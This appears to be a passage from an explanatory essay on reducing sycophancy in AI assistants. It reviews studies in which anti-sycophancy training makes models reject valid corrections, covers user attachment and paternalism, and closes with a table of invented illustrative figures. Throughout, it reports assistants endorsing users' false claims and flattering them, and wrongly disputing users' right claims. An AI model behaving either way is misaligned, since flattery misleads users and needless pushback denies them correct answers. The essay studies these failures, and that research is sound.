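Fine-tuning made the models better at resisting errors, but they then rejected most valid corrections. The table has no acceptance rate for untreated models, so the closest baseline is the step-by-step prompt, which involves no training. SMART, the researchers' own method, rewards each reasoning step that makes the model more certain of the correct answer. It did better on both tests, so the tendency to reject valid corrections is avoidable, at least on questions with known answers.

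Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found the same problem with a different design. They trained four models to keep a right answer when the user objected without giving a reason. They also measured how often each model corrected a wrong answer after seeing evidence. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, the training made the model 33 points less likely to abandon a right answer, but also 54 points less likely to correct a wrong one when given a note with the evidence.

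Three of the models became more resistant to pressure on all four datasets, but in 9 of those 12 cases they got worse on at least one measure of responding to evidence. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, had rarely given in before, and the training made it give in more. Training on both skills together worked better, but in 7 of 16 cases they didn't both improve. Ma and colleagues found that the two behaviours depend on many of the same model components, which may be why they are hard to separate.

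Buchan saw a milder version of this without training the model. He added a signal for disagreement to Llama-3's activations while it answered. This reduced agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, but it also reduced agreement with established facts, such as the Earth being round, by 20%.

The size of the trade-off depends partly on how much the model is allowed to write before it answers, according to *Room to Reconsider* (2026). Developers should therefore test replies of the length users get.

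Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, try to prevent stubbornness by charging for needless objections as well as for sycophancy:

reward = η × accuracy − α × clarifying questions − β × needless objections − γ × agreement with a misleading user

The four Greek letters are weights. A model that objects to everything loses reward through β, and one that agrees with every misleading user loses it through γ. The reported results were less sycophancy and better task performance. But the simulated users offered either no opinion or a wrong one, so the method still needs a test with users who are right.

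### Users who leave

There seem to be no published figures on how many people stop using an assistant because it flatters them less. The nearest evidence comes from the retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. Some were deeply attached to it, and one wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it".

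The 0.1% figure probably understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it, since OpenAI had announced that option for paying subscribers. The figure also reflects attachment to the whole model, including its writing style and the habits people had built around it. A developer can't use it to predict how many customers would leave because of an audit.

The developer could measure this loss directly by keeping a random group of users on the unaudited version for at least three months. A shorter trial might exaggerate the loss, as it would have when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. The developer should also ask people why they left. Users who leave for a more flattering rival gain nothing from the audit, which is a good reason to correct the café owner's sums in a friendly tone.

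### The charge of paternalism

Some people recognize flattery and enjoy it anyway. Caddy (2026), in *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying*, quotes a user who finds the praise sycophantic "but it gives me dopamine hits". A developer who trains this praise away seems to be acting paternalistically, by overriding people's choices for their own good.

The objection is much weaker when the response is wrong, because nobody chooses to rely on a mistake they don't know about. An auditor can also show the original rater the missing facts and ask for a new rating. If the café owner gave the glowing reply 5 out of 5 but lowers it to 2 after seeing the local rents, correcting the label follows her own better-informed judgment. The shoppers in the hindsight experiment did much the same.

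A later judgment isn't always better. A café owner who received sound advice may still blame the assistant if roadworks put the café out of business. Someone who still holds a false belief that the assistant endorsed won't lower the rating. Many users will never answer a follow-up question, and those who do may be unusually grateful or angry. Showing people the missing facts straight away avoids some of these problems, but only if the auditor has the facts and the person accepts them.

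Even a fully informed user can't decide for everyone else, because training on her ratings changes the assistant's default behaviour for people who would hate the praise and people it might harm. Sam Altman wrote in August 2025 that most users can tell reality from fiction or role-play "but a small percentage cannot". A personal setting can give her the praise she likes without imposing it on other users.

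The developer should override raters' approval mainly when a response contains an error or leaves out something the user would want to know. Experts don't agree that a soft tone is sycophantic, so auditors have little basis for treating it as a fault.

### Measures to report together

A developer who reports only a fall in sycophancy may be hiding any of these losses in helpfulness. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) is a useful start because it defines agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise separately. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* reports separate accuracy figures for users who are right, are wrong, or give no answer. The table adds users' ratings and uses invented figures to compare an assistant before and after a round of corrections.

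| Measure | Definition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful agreement | Share of users' wrong claims that the assistant endorses | 40% | 20% |
| Wrongful pushback | Share of users' right claims that the assistant disputes | 3% | 12% |
| Task success | Share of tasks completed correctly when the user states no opinion | 75% | 74% |
| Immediate rating | Average score out of 5 just after the reply | 4.3 | 4.0 |
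| Delayed rating | Average score from the same users after they learn the outcome | 3.6 | 3.5 |

Wrongful agreement has halved, but wrongful pushback has quadrupled. If users are right in 80% of their claims, wrongful agreement has fallen from 8% to 4% of all claims, while wrongful pushback has risen from 2.4% to 9.6%. The assistant therefore mishandles 13.6% of claims, up from 10.4%. The change is worthwhile only if endorsing a wrong claim does more than 1.8 times as much harm as disputing a right one. That may be true of medical advice, but probably not of trivia, so the developer should report results for each topic separately.

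The lower immediate rating is not alarming by itself, since users may miss the flattery. But if the corrections had helped them, the delayed rating should have risen. It has slipped instead, which suggests that the assistant has lost something users valued even after they knew how things turned out. The developer should also report how many users gave a delayed rating, because the average excludes those who have left the service.
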